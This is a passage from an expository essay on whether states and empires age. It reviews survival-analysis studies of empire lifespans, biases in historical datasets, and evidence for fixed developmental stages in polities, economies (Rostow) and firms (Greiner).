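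## Whether the risk of collapse rises with age

Since 2011, several researchers have used lists of states and their dates to test whether a state's risk of ending rises with age. Most found that age made no difference, but the largest study found that the risk rose for about two centuries and then levelled off.

### How survival analysis works

These researchers used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods developed to study how long patients live. For each age, they count the cases that reached it and work out what share ended soon afterwards. If 80 states reach the age of 50 and 8 of them fall before 60, the hazard rate for that decade is 10%. States that fell before 50 do not affect the figure. Cases that have not ended are useful too, because a company that has lasted 30 years so far counts as a survivor at every age up to 30.

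The hazard rates determine how many cases reach any given age. If *H*(*t*) is the total of the yearly hazard rates up to age *t*, the share still standing at that age is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*H*(*t*))

In humans, the risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). An 80-year-old therefore has seven to ten times the risk of a 60-year-old, and few people live past 100. If the hazard rate (the risk of ending at a given age) is constant, lifespans follow the memoryless (exponential) distribution, and knowing how long something has lasted doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. The hazard rate can also rise for a while and then level off, so that risk increases with age only up to a point.

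The table applies these three shapes to states. The constant rate corresponds to an average lifespan of 298 years, and the other two rows use invented figures.

| Shape of the hazard rate | Chance that a new state falls within ten years | At age 100 | At age 200 | At age 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century | 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Constant | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Rises for two centuries, then levels off | 2% | 4% | 6% | 6% |

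Many researchers fit a formula called the Weibull distribution, in which one number, *k*, determines how risk changes with age. The hazard rate rises with age if *k* is above 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) uses this distribution to model how long signs of alien technology might last.

### Lists in which age makes no difference

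Samuel Arbesman published the first of these studies, *The Life-Spans of Empires*, in 2011. He used political scientist Rein Taagepera's list of 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, and Arbesman concluded that their lifespans approximately followed an exponential distribution. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprinted the data, so we can calculate the hazard rate for each century of life.

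| Age reached | Empires that reached it | Ended within the next century | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 14 | 34% |
| 100 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 200 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 300 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 400 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

The risk of collapse shows no clear trend with age. An empire that had lasted 400 years was about as likely as a new one to survive the next century, although only six empires lasted that long.

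In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the test with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Three economists had compiled the list to study how empires affected trade, so they had no reason to favour any particular lifespan. The empires' lifespans had an average of 298 years, a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. An exponential distribution with the same average would have a median of 207 and a standard deviation of 298.

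Ciliberti then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of empires that reached each age and the share that the model predicts. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model is right. It was 0.71, far above 0.05, the level below which a model is usually rejected. Ciliberti notes in a footnote that this does not prove that the model is right.

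If he is right, the chance that a new empire lasts at least 250 years is

*S*(250) = e^(−250/298) ≈ 0.43

For an empire that is already 250 years old, the chance of lasting another 250 is the share that reach 500 divided by the share that reach 250:

*S*(500)/*S*(250) = e^(−500/298)/e^(−250/298) = e^(−250/298) ≈ 0.43

On these figures, more than four in ten empires outlast Glubb's 250 years, and those that do face the same risk of collapse as before, so 250 years is not a special age.

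Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached the same conclusion from several lists. In his Oxford talk *Do civilizations age?*, he pointed out that most explanations of decline, whether they blame moral decay, complexity or environmental damage, imply that risk should grow over time. Sivadas, in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, reports that Sandberg found exponentially distributed lifespans in datasets besides Arbesman's.

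Sandberg also considered how risk could rise without ageing. As Harper explains in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, a civilisation changes its surroundings and may create new dangers there, even if it works as well as ever. For example, a farming state might grow rich and attract raiders. Lifespans alone could not distinguish this from ageing, because the hazard rate would rise in both cases.

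Such lists can easily mislead. Harper drew opposite conclusions from the same 87 ancient lifespans, which Luke Kemp had published in 2019. He concluded in one paper that civilisations do not age, but in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* he concluded that they do, and put their half-life at about 840 years. That figure cannot be right, because the curve he fitted to the ranked lifespans puts the median lifespan at about 240 years. The paper that found no ageing also gives the wrong half-life, 82 years, when its own hazard rate of 0.35% a year implies 198. Its conclusion that civilisations do not age still fits the data better.

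### Dynasties, emperors and companies

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2012), in *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms*, fitted Weibull curves to 31 Chinese dynasties and 28 Egyptian ones. For China, *k* was 0.999, meaning an almost constant risk. For Egypt it was 1.423, meaning the risk rose with age. Both figures are uncertain because the samples are small. By the standard formula, the 95% range is about 0.7 to 1.3 for China and 1.0 to 1.8 for Egypt, so the two countries might have had the same pattern.

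A constant risk of collapse could explain why hardly any Chinese dynasties lasted longer than 300 years, so they need not have a natural limit. Washington State University's article presents such a limit as an established fact about the past two thousand years. The 31 dynasties in Chen and colleagues' list lasted 98 years on average. With a constant risk and that average, only about 5% of dynasties would last longer than 300 years, and the chance that none of the 31 would is nearly one in four. The apparent limit also depends on how dynasties are counted, because the list splits the Song dynasty into two parts, which together lasted 319 years.

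Reigns are shorter and better dated than dynasties. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood reported that the reigns of China's emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, and an emperor who had already ruled for 20 years had the same chance of lasting ten more as a new one. His age when he took the throne made no difference either. Haywood and his colleagues suggested that rulers are so well protected that only an exceptional threat can end a reign, and that such threats arrive at random.

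If emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate even though emperors aged, a constant rate for empires does not prove that empires don't age. Other dangers, such as coups, may have ended most reigns before old age mattered.

The same team found a constant rate among 53 Roman emperors, but this result is less secure. Nikitin (2018), in *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data*, applied other statistical tests to the same reigns. Some accepted the exponential distribution that a constant rate implies, and others rejected it. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) reports that an emperor's risk of violent death was high at first, fell until his thirteenth year of rule and then rose quickly. It should be even harder to establish how risk changed with age for ancient states, because Roman historians left unusually good records of their emperors.

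Companies provide far more cases. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, in *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's risk of disappearing stayed roughly constant as it aged, and about half of all companies disappeared within a decade of being listed, whatever their line of business. This supports Penrose's view that firms do not have an inherited life course. However, the study measured age from a company's stock market listing, so it left out the earliest years. Many companies also disappeared because they were bought by another company, which can be a sign of success.

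### The study that found a rising risk

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply with age for about two centuries and then stayed roughly constant at the higher level. They found this pattern both in MOROS, a list they assembled of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and in 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of coded historical and archaeological information.

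The team concluded that new states have "some benefit of youth in terms of survival chances" (quoted in Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). They called the result the first quantitative support for the idea that states become less resilient over time.

This is evidence for ageing, but only in a limited sense. A 200-year-old state was more likely to fall than a 50-year-old one, as a life-cycle model predicts, but the risk was no higher at 800 years, whereas a person's risk of death keeps rising. The result also doesn't show that states have a typical lifespan. Resilience's title is misleading because "shelf life" implies that most states last about the same time. The average is roughly 200 years, but because the risk levels off after that age, some states would last much longer.

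Scheffer and colleagues found, as Ciliberti did, that a state's risk of collapse is roughly constant after about 200 years. They disagree about whether younger states are safer.

*Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in modern Africa, found that in many countries the risk of a change of polity was high at first, then settled down and eventually rose again. But a change of regime is a smaller event than the end of a state, so this result does not directly contradict the finding that younger states are less likely to end.

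### Why the studies disagree

The researchers counted different things. Ciliberti's list treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an end date can mark a full collapse, a coup, a change of dynasty or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. Two of these, Venice and Elam (in what is now Iran), are among the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's list. Removing both would lower Ciliberti's average only to about 283 years, so the larger question is when to count a change of government as an ending.

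*why civilizations collapse* (2024) quotes Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, as saying that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". A historian who counts a reinvention as the end of one society and the start of another will record shorter lifespans than one who sees a single continuous society.

Many dates are also rounded. About a third of the lifespans in Arbesman's list are whole centuries, but we would expect roughly a tenth if historians knew them to the nearest decade. Arbesman lists four empires at exactly 100 years. If they really lasted 99 years, the share that ended in their first century rises from 34% to 44%. MOROS handles uncertain dates better by giving the lowest and highest credible estimates where experts disagree.

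States missing from the data may matter more. A kingdom that lasted five years left fewer coins, inscriptions and chronicles than one that lasted five hundred, and historians are less likely to list it. Kemp also required a state's institutions to work without depending on its ruler's charisma. This definition is sensible, but excluding governments that collapsed when their founders died makes young states look safer than they were.

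Suppose that every state had a constant risk of 0.5% a year, but that the chance of a state appearing in the records was 1 − e^(−*t*/100), where *t* is its lifespan in years. A state that lasted 10 years would then have about a 10% chance of being recorded, and one that lasted a century would have a 63% chance. A researcher working from the records would calculate these hazard rates:

| Age of state | True yearly risk | Yearly risk calculated from the records |
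|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| 400 | 0.50% | 0.49% |

This looks much like the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues found, although no state in the example becomes more likely to collapse as it gets older. But the example assumes that historians have missed more than a third of the states that lasted a century. If they had missed mainly states that lasted less than about 30 years, the apparent rise in risk would be nearly over by age 100. Missing states could therefore easily explain part of the rise, but they would have to be very numerous to explain all of it.

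### When a good fit means little

The *p*-value of 0.71 is also too high. The usual tables for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assume that the researcher chose the average before looking at the data. Ciliberti estimated it from the data, which brings the predicted curve closer to the observations. In 1969, the statistician Hubert Lilliefors published a version of the test that allows for this. A rough correction reduces Ciliberti's figure to about 0.45, which is still no reason to reject a constant risk.

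The correction makes more difference to Arbesman's list. With the durations that Discover printed, the uncorrected test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08 and does not reject the exponential distribution, but the corrected test gives about 0.01 and rejects it. The distribution fits poorly because the list has too few short-lived empires. Only one of the 41 lasted less than 50 years, whereas we would expect about eight if the risk were constant.

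So Arbesman's list, which first suggested that empires don't age, may contain the same benefit of youth that Scheffer and colleagues found, or it may simply leave out short-lived empires. Ciliberti's list includes several states that lasted only a few years, such as Queen Zenobia's kingdom at Palmyra and the Third Reich. This is some reason to think that Arbesman's list left such states out, although Ciliberti's may include too many of them if its compilers were generous about what counted as an empire.

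Researchers can also miss real ageing when their list is small. If they fit a Weibull curve to 41 lifespans with a true *k* of 1, their estimate could easily be off by 0.24 either way. A *k* of 1.24 would make a state's yearly risk about 65% higher at age 400 than at age 50. With 168 lifespans, the margin shrinks to about 0.12, which would still allow an increase of about 28%. Researchers can therefore use these lists to rule out anything like human ageing, but not a slow rise in risk.

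Even these margins are too narrow, because they assume the states fell independently, and some fell together. Kemp gives the example of the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean and Near East, whose collapse historians roughly date to 1177 BC.

### How differences between states can hide ageing

Even a complete list of states with perfect dates could hide a rise in the risk of collapse with age, because the most fragile states fall early and leave sturdier ones behind. Demographers call this vulnerability "frailty". *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of health in medieval London, warns that hidden differences in frailty make it hard to interpret patterns of death in a population.

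The early loss of fragile states can cancel out the effect of ageing exactly. Let *z* be a state's fragility, and let its own yearly risk at age *t* be *zb*e^(*bt*), which grows at a steady rate *b*. The chance that this state is still standing at age *t* is e^(−*z*(e^(*bt*) − 1)). Now suppose that fragility varies between states according to an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Averaging over all of them gives

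*S*(*t*) = ∫ e^(−*z*) · e^(−*z*(e^(*bt*) − 1)) d*z* = ∫ e^(−*z*e^(*bt*)) d*z* = e^(−*bt*)

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. This is the survival curve for a constant risk of *b*. If *b* is 1/298, it is the curve that Ciliberti fitted to his data, even though every state's own risk doubles about every 207 years.

For this to happen, the most fragile tenth of states would have to start with at least 22 times the risk of the sturdiest tenth. That may not be absurd, since Ciliberti's list runs from kingdoms that lasted a few years to the Pandyan dynasty of southern India, which lasted about two thousand. But there is no independent evidence that the differences took this form, so the calculation shows only that ageing is possible.

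The same model can produce a plateau if the average starting risk is set lower than *b*. The risk for the whole group then rises at first and levels off at *b*, even though every surviving state keeps ageing. The level risk that Scheffer and colleagues found after two centuries therefore does not show that states stop ageing at that point.

The risk of collapse can also rise and then level off when age itself does not weaken states. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, suggest treating a lifespan as the time it takes a randomly changing quantity to reach a fatal level. For a state, that quantity might be its reserves of money, soldiers and loyalty. A new state with ample reserves is unlikely to run out at once, so the risk starts low. It rises as some states come close to the limit, then levels off once the distribution of reserves among the surviving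 states becomes stable. A state with low reserves is in danger whatever its age, and a run of good harvests can rebuild an old state's reserves and make it as safe as a new one.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know more about each state than its dates. If older states still fell more often than younger ones with similar resources, neighbours and institutions, that would be much better evidence of ageing.

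### Whether an empire's size shows its age

Researchers can track a state's size over its life. Ciliberti estimated size by counting how many modern countries each empire covered at each date. This is a crude measure, because an empire might lose a large part of China without changing the count, but losing a corner of Europe could remove several countries. He then rescaled each empire's lifespan to run from 0 at its start to 1 at its end, and averaged the results.

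The average empire started at about two-thirds of its greatest size, grew for the first 80% of its life, and then shrank, though it was still close to its average size when it ended. The shrinking came mainly from empires that lasted more than about three centuries. Shorter-lived empires grew to about 50% above their starting size and stayed there until they fell. This fits poorly with a life-cycle model, since many empires ended without a visible decline beforehand.

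The curve cannot be used to forecast, because we cannot know that an empire has completed 80% of its life without knowing when it will end. A 240-year-old empire has completed 80% of its life if it will last 300 years, but only 24% if it will last 1,000. Dividing empires into long-lived and short-lived has the same problem, because nobody knows in advance which group an empire belongs to.

Ciliberti also gives two ages for the peak. When he converts the curve into years, he puts the peak two and a half centuries after an empire's birth, which is 80% of the average lifespan. In the conclusion, he puts it at "roughly one century". He does not explain the difference. Since the peak comes at a different age in each empire, we couldn't use either figure to predict when a particular empire will stop growing.

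Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, built decline into an equation for size. If *x* is an empire's territory and *t* is the time since its peak, then

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − e^(*αt*))

where *r* sets the pace of growth and *α* is the rate at which a burden of administration and coordination builds up. They call the burden the "chronophage", or time-eater. Before the peak *t* is negative, so the empire grows, and afterwards it shrinks. The burden depends only on time, so it would keep growing even if the empire stopped expanding.

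The curve fits 14 empires fairly well, but this does not show that empires have to decline, because any curve of this form with positive *r* and *α* rises once and falls once. The researchers also chose empires whose histories suited a single rise and fall, and explained why they had left out Rome, Byzantium and the Ottomans, which reorganised, recovered lost ground or stayed large for centuries. They smoothed away some sudden losses as well. They attributed one of these, Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, to the way the sources recorded territory, although Brazil did declare independence in 1822.

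Staffing figures for Britain's Colonial Service provide some outside evidence for the burden. The service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or between 5% and 6% a year, which is reasonably close to the fitted *α* of 7% for Britain. However, growing staff numbers do not show that administration caused the empire's decline, particularly as Britain fought two world wars in the same period.

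### What might make states more fragile

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several reasons why states might lose resilience over their first two centuries. States may damage the land and water they depend on. Their institutions may become more complex and harder to maintain, as Tainter argued. Inequality may grow, and rulers may set up institutions that take wealth from everyone else. Rivalry within the elite may increase, and disease may spread in crowded cities. *The vulnerability of aging states* distinguishes these slow changes from the conquests, coups, droughts and earthquakes that bring a state down, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what enables a state to withstand such shocks.

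The computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* provides one possible explanation for the timing. A farming state's population grows until there are too few elite positions for the people who want them, and the state breaks down. The first states begin with few people and last about 500 years, while later ones start with larger populations and last only about 200. About 30% of states fall this way, and their neighbours annex the rest. All of the largest empires break down from within, because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them.

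The simulation shows that competition for elite positions could produce crises about every two centuries. But the programmer built this cause into the model, so the result is not evidence that real states fell for this reason. The simulation also suggests that an analysis of real states should account for size, because an old state may be in more danger from its own elites simply from having grown large.

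We can't tell from the survival data which of these explanations is right, because the data include the dates when states began and ended but not how unequal the states were, how much soil they had lost or how many officials they employed. Researchers still have to find out whether these problems usually grew during a state's first two centuries, whether the states that had them fell sooner, and why the risk stopped rising after that. The main analysis ends in 1800, so it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for modern states.

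Kemp wants to add the causes and consequences of each ending to MOROS, and to separate true collapses from changes of ruler. If coups and changes of dynasty account for most of the rise in risk, then ruling families become more fragile with age, as Ibn Khaldun believed, and the states they govern may not age at all. If the risk rises just as steeply when researchers count only the collapse of a whole government, the case that states age will be stronger.

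## Whether stages come in a fixed order

A stage model can be right even if states do not age. Researchers have looked for a fixed order of stages in polities, national economies and business firms, and the evidence is strongest for polities and weakest for firms.

### Traits that build on one another

Guttman scaling is a way to look for an order among cases without knowing their dates. The sociologist Louis Guttman devised it in the 1940s for attitude surveys, but an arithmetic test is a simpler example. Pupils who can do long division can nearly always subtract, while many who can subtract cannot do long division. If all the skills tested can be ranked this way, a teacher who knows the hardest question a pupil got right can work out which others the pupil got right.

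To apply this to societies, a researcher lists traits from most common to rarest, then checks whether each society with a rare trait also has all the more common ones. The six societies in this table illustrate the method but are not a fair sample.

| Society | Farming | Chiefs above the village | Cities | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San hunter-gatherers (southern Africa) | no | no | no | no |
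| Iban (Borneo) | yes | no | no | no |
| Tahiti before European contact | yes | yes | no | no |
| Inca Empire | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Medieval Java | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Calusa (Florida) | no | yes | no | no |

The first five societies fit the scale perfectly. The Calusa do not, because they lived mainly by fishing but had a paramount chief who ruled many villages. Changing one of the table's 24 entries would make them fit, so the "coefficient of reproducibility", the share of entries that agree with the scale, is 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96. Researchers usually ask for at least 0.9. The coefficient can make a scale look better than it is, though, because guessing the more common answer for each trait, without using the scale, would get 17 of the 24 entries right, or 71%.

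In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro used the technique to rank 100 societies on several hundred traits. In *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution* (2004), Peter Peregrine, Carol Ember and Melvin Ember applied it to societies known from archaeology and concluded that some patterns in cultural evolution are universal. *The Contours of Cultural Evolution* cites their paper in support of a simple explanation for such patterns, which is that people make new institutions by combining existing ones and then use the results in later combinations.

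The scale in the table above does not show the order in which societies gained the four traits, because it would look the same if every society had begun with all of them and lost them from right to left. Reading it as a sequence in time would repeat the mistake for which Nisbet criticised Parsons, who had arranged unrelated peoples as levels of one series. Archaeologists can test the order because they can date their finds, and Peregrine (2004) argues that comparing ancient cultures over time is a particularly valuable way to study cultural evolution. The direct test is to record when each trait first appeared in each region and count how often the expected order was reversed. Even then, regions are not independent of each other. The Javanese, for example, adapted their script from Indian ones, so they did not have to invent writing once they had cities.

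### A family tree of Pacific societies

Many societies left no dated record of how they governed themselves. In *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia*, Currie, Greenhill and colleagues (2010) tried to reconstruct this history from the relationships between languages. They studied Austronesian-speaking societies, whose ancestors left Taiwan about 5,200 years ago and settled islands from Madagascar to Easter Island. *Societies evolve slowly, just like biological species* (2010) reports that the researchers sampled 84 societies and measured political complexity by counting layers of authority.

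The blogger Razib Khan describes the four levels in *The rise and crash of civilizations*. In an "acephalous" society, such as the Iban, nobody has authority above the local leader. A simple chiefdom has one layer of authority above the local leader, a complex chiefdom has two, and a state has three or more. Easter Island was a simple chiefdom, Tahiti a complex one and Java a state.

The researchers took a family tree of 400 Austronesian languages, built the way biologists build trees of species, and marked each society's level at the tip of its branch. They then compared six models of how societies might have moved between levels to see which made the pattern at the tips most probable. Four levels allow twelve direct changes between them. A model in which societies move only one level at a time allows six, three up and three down.

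We can use the tips of the tree to infer how societies moved between levels, because close relatives have had little time to diverge. Suppose societies rise one level at a time, once every thousand years on average, and never decline. A century after two societies split, each has only about a 0.5% chance of having gained two or more levels. After a thousand years, the chance is about 26%. If societies could also jump two levels at once, we would expect large differences between close relatives much more often.

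In the best-fitting model, complexity rises and falls one level at a time. A close second was a model in which societies rise only one level at a time but can fall by one or several. The four models that fit worse included those in which societies could skip levels as they rose, and Currie and colleagues concluded that these societies had not made large jumps in complexity.

This is the best quantitative evidence that political stages come in order, at least as societies become more complex. It is weaker evidence about collapse. In the best model, societies lose their layers as gradually as they gain them. The summary of the news report *Societies evolve in steps* (Smith, 2010) says that complexity "can decline rapidly", but this comes from the second-best model. Both models let societies return to an earlier stage, which organisms cannot do. A complex chiefdom may become a simple one and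 later become complex again.

Some of the order is also built into the measure. A society must have two layers of authority before it can add a third, unless it adds the second and third at once. A society that added two layers in quick succession would look much like one that added them together. Villages can skip the intermediate levels when a state conquers them, but if they then adopt the conquerors' language, they no longer have their own branch on the tree.

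### What language can show about politics

Smith quotes Carneiro as saying that he did not know how one gets from a tree of languages to political evolution. Jared Diamond replied that the researchers used the languages only to work out which societies were related, and that languages are generally a good guide to this.

In *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021) give good reasons to trust the tree itself. In simulations, researchers still recovered roughly the right tree when languages borrowed about 15% of the features studied every thousand years. Perhaps 25 of the 400 Austronesian languages are in the wrong place on the tree, and its dates for when people reached each region match the archaeological and genetic evidence well. Simon Greenhill and Russell Gray, who co-wrote the review, had also worked on the political study, so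 they were not outsiders to the dispute.

They are more cautious about using such a tree to trace other things. People may inherit their basic vocabulary from their ancestors but copy their form of government from their neighbours. The review cites a family tree of football codes in which Canadian football appears close to the American varieties, although it descends from rugby. If chiefdoms spread by imitation in the same way, a method that assumes inheritance would reconstruct the wrong history.

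The anthropologist Gary Feinman raised a different problem, also reported by Smith. The tree traces people spreading across an ocean, whereas theories of political evolution usually concern changes within one region. Some of the declines in the reconstruction may therefore have occurred when settlers left a chiefdom and founded a society with one less layer of authority, without the chiefdom itself collapsing.

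A later study of 97 societies, *Coevolution of religious and political authority in Austronesian societies*, reached a compatible result. The earliest Austronesian speakers probably had only local leaders, while the ancestors of the Polynesians probably had authorities above the local level. The study also relied on an Austronesian language tree, so it would share any error from assuming inheritance.

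We also do not know whether continental societies behaved the same way. Khan suspects that a larger sample would favour sudden falls, because parts of the Roman Empire seem to have lost several levels at once. Britain, for example, went from belonging to an empire to having dozens of petty kings. Diamond (2010), in *Political evolution*, asked whether the method could ever work for speakers of Indo-European languages, since so many branches of that language tree have died out.

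### Size, then records, then size again

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, used dated records instead of a tree. They followed 30 regions on six continents century by century, each from early farming until just before it industrialised, using 414 observations of 285 polities from Seshat.

An earlier team led by Peter Turchin, one of Seshat's founders, had condensed 51 facts about each polity into nine measures, such as population, territory and writing. It then used principal component analysis to find the combination of measures along which the polities differed most. That combination accounted for 77% of the variation. All nine measures contributed to it positively, so it works as a general score for complexity, and polities' scores nearly always rose over time.

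Shin and colleagues looked at the next combination, which accounts for only 6% of the variation. Its weights show what it measures.

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Territory | −0.35 |
| Population of the capital | −0.27 |
| Population of the polity | −0.25 |
| Levels of hierarchy | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.12 |
| Texts | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.31 |

A polity's score on this second combination falls when its size grows faster than its ability to keep records and make payments, and rises when that ability catches up. The researchers found that the average score fell, rose and then fell again as general complexity increased. They concluded that polities grow mainly in size until they reach a "Scale Threshold", then mainly improve their writing, money and other means of handling information until they reach an "Information Threshold", and then grow mainly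 in size again.

The Kansai region of Japan illustrates the middle of this sequence. Around AD 400 it was just short of the second threshold, and its rulers were extending their interests into Korea. By 500 it had crossed that threshold, and the elite were preparing to register and control commoners directly. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies on the Chinese model. This fits the order well, but the Japanese got many of their new tools from abroad, so Kansai is poor evidence that one stage develops from another through internal change.

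A polity's place on the line also does not show how old it is. Upper Egypt appears near the second threshold around 2100 BC, during the disorder that followed the Old Kingdom, whose rulers had built the great pyramids more than four centuries earlier.

Seshat's scoring may exaggerate the three phases. The score for writing is lowest when a polity has none and cannot rise once it has every kind of record on the list, so early and late growth have to show up mostly as size. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling might explain why the most complex polities look so alike. It would not explain why writing and money develop in the middle of the range. The scoring allows for a tiny polity with elaborate records, but the researchers found none.

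The Americas fit less well. Most of the American societies in the sample never crossed the first threshold, though Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, came close around 1200. The researchers suggest that without animals to carry people or heavy loads, American societies could not easily grow large enough to need writing. They would therefore ask why North American societies stayed small rather than why they did not develop writing.

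The Inca grew large with neither writing nor coins. Their region crossed the Information Threshold in the fifteenth century with an extremely low score for records and money. They kept accounts on knotted cords called quipus, so an empire needed some way of keeping records, but not necessarily writing. The sample also leaves out the Maya, who would make a good test because they had full writing but lived in many rival kingdoms.

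The researchers drew their main conclusions by looking at graphs rather than by formally testing the sequence, and they call the database "still quite small". The next step would be to set both thresholds, then check whether regions outside the sample cross them in the same order.

### How far to trust the codes

Any study of this kind depends on people turning historical scholarship into numbers. Slingerland, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Coding culture*, explain that Seshat relies mainly on research assistants to code each polity and on experts to check their work, but that it is hard to assess how much the experts have checked. Some questions need little judgement, such as whether a people had bronze weapons, but scholars still disagree about others, such as whether the Shang, who ruled in China over three thousand years ago, believed in a high god.

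A dispute about Seshat shows how much missing data can affect a result. In 2019 several of its founders reported in *Nature* that complex societies arose before belief in moralising gods. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, other researchers then found that most of the relevant entries were blank and that the team had counted the blanks as evidence that such gods were absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the paper was retracted in 2021.

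Shin and colleagues used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, instead of treating blanks as absences. This is much safer, but it assumes that poorly recorded polities follow the same pattern as well-recorded ones. Their measures are also easier to code than beliefs about gods, since writing and coins leave physical traces, though these can perish. If a small early polity kept its accounts on bark or palm leaves, archaeologists may find evidence only of its size and date its first writing too late.

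### Rostow's take-off

W. W. Rostow proposed the best-known stages for national economies in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960). An economy begins as a traditional society, acquires the preconditions for growth, takes off, drives to maturity, and arrives at an age of high mass consumption. Most of these stages have vague boundaries, but the take-off requires investment to rise from 5% or less of national income to more than 10% over two or three decades. It also requires at least one fast-growing manufacturing industry and institutions able to spread the growth.

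The figures come from a simple relation. If an economy needs *v* units of new capital to produce one more unit of yearly output, and invests a share *s* of its income, then its rate of growth is

*g* = *s*/*v*

Rostow took *v* to be about 3.5. Investing 5% of national income then gives growth of 1.4% a year, so income per head stays flat if the population grows at the same rate. With the same population growth, investing 10% gives growth of 2.9%, so income per head rises by about 1.5% a year and doubles in roughly half a century.

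Rostow dated the take-off to 1783–1802 in Britain, 1843–1860 in the United States, 1850–1873 in Germany and 1878–1900 in Japan. Because he gave dates and a figure, other economists could check his claims. Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop national accounts, did so at a conference on the theory in 1960. Kuznets found neither the doubling of investment Rostow described nor a sudden jump in growth in the decades Rostow named. Investment had mostly risen gradually. Kuznets also complained that Rostow had not explained clearly how to tell a take-off from the stages before and after it.

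Later work on Britain supports Kuznets on how fast investment rose. The economic historian Nick Crafts estimated that investment was about 6% of national income in 1760, 8% in 1801 and nearly 12% in 1831. The share doubled, but over some seventy years rather than the two decades Rostow proposed.

Rostow replied that a take-off does not show up in national totals because it begins in a few leading industries, such as cotton in Britain. His reply has some merit, since cotton could undergo a revolution while the national total grew smoothly. Britain's imports of raw cotton grew about eightfold between 1780 and 1800, or 11% a year. But an industry that made up 1% of the economy and grew at that rate would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to national growth, too little to detect in eighteenth-century accounts.

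However, this reply leaves the theory without a measurable marker. Nearly every industrialising country has some fast-growing industry, and a historian who knows when the country became rich can usually find one at the right time. To make the claim testable again, Rostow would have needed to say how large a leading industry must be, how fast it must grow, and how soon the rest of the economy must follow.

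The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that countries which industrialised late found substitutes for the preconditions Britain had met and they lacked. British manufacturers could draw on private wealth built up through trade and farming. Germany had less of it, so large banks raised the money and supervised the firms they lent to. Russia in the 1890s had too little capital or trust for banks to do this, so the state taxed the peasants to pay for railways and heavy industry.

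Gerschenkron believed that backward countries industrialised in great spurts, and that the further behind they were, the sharper the spurt. This agrees with Rostow that growth can start abruptly, but it contradicts any theory in which every country has to repeat the same preparation. Rostow answered that he had never expected the preconditions to look the same everywhere, and that different routes could lead to the same take-off.

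That answer is reasonable, but it makes a precondition harder to test. One counterexample can refute the claim that a country needs a wealthy merchant class before it can industrialise, whereas the claim that it needs some source of capital is close to a truism. A useful version would say in advance which sources can work, and exclude at least some that a country might try.

The later stages are not assured either. Rostow tentatively dated India's take-off from 1952. Investment there rose well above 10% of national income, but income per head grew slowly until about 1980. Argentina was among the world's richer countries before the First World War and then fell far behind the leaders. Rostow's sequence does not end in decline, and in 1971 he added a sixth stage, the search for quality, in which rich societies turn from goods to things such as health and education.

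### Greiner's crises of growth

Rostow's book also influenced business scholars. The management professor Larry Greiner had his own model, closer to the idea of growing pains. In *Evolution and revolution as organizations grow*, first published in 1972, he argued that each phase of steady growth ends in turmoil, and that a company moves on only if it resolves it.

Greiner named the phases after what drives growth in each: creativity, direction, delegation, coordination and collaboration. In his model, the solution to one crisis causes the next. A few inventive founders start a company, but they manage it badly as it gets bigger. A strong manager takes over and gives it direction, until the people below want more freedom. Delegation gives them that freedom, but top managers then feel they are losing control. They coordinate everyone with rules and procedures, which become red tape, and the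 company turns to collaboration to solve that problem.

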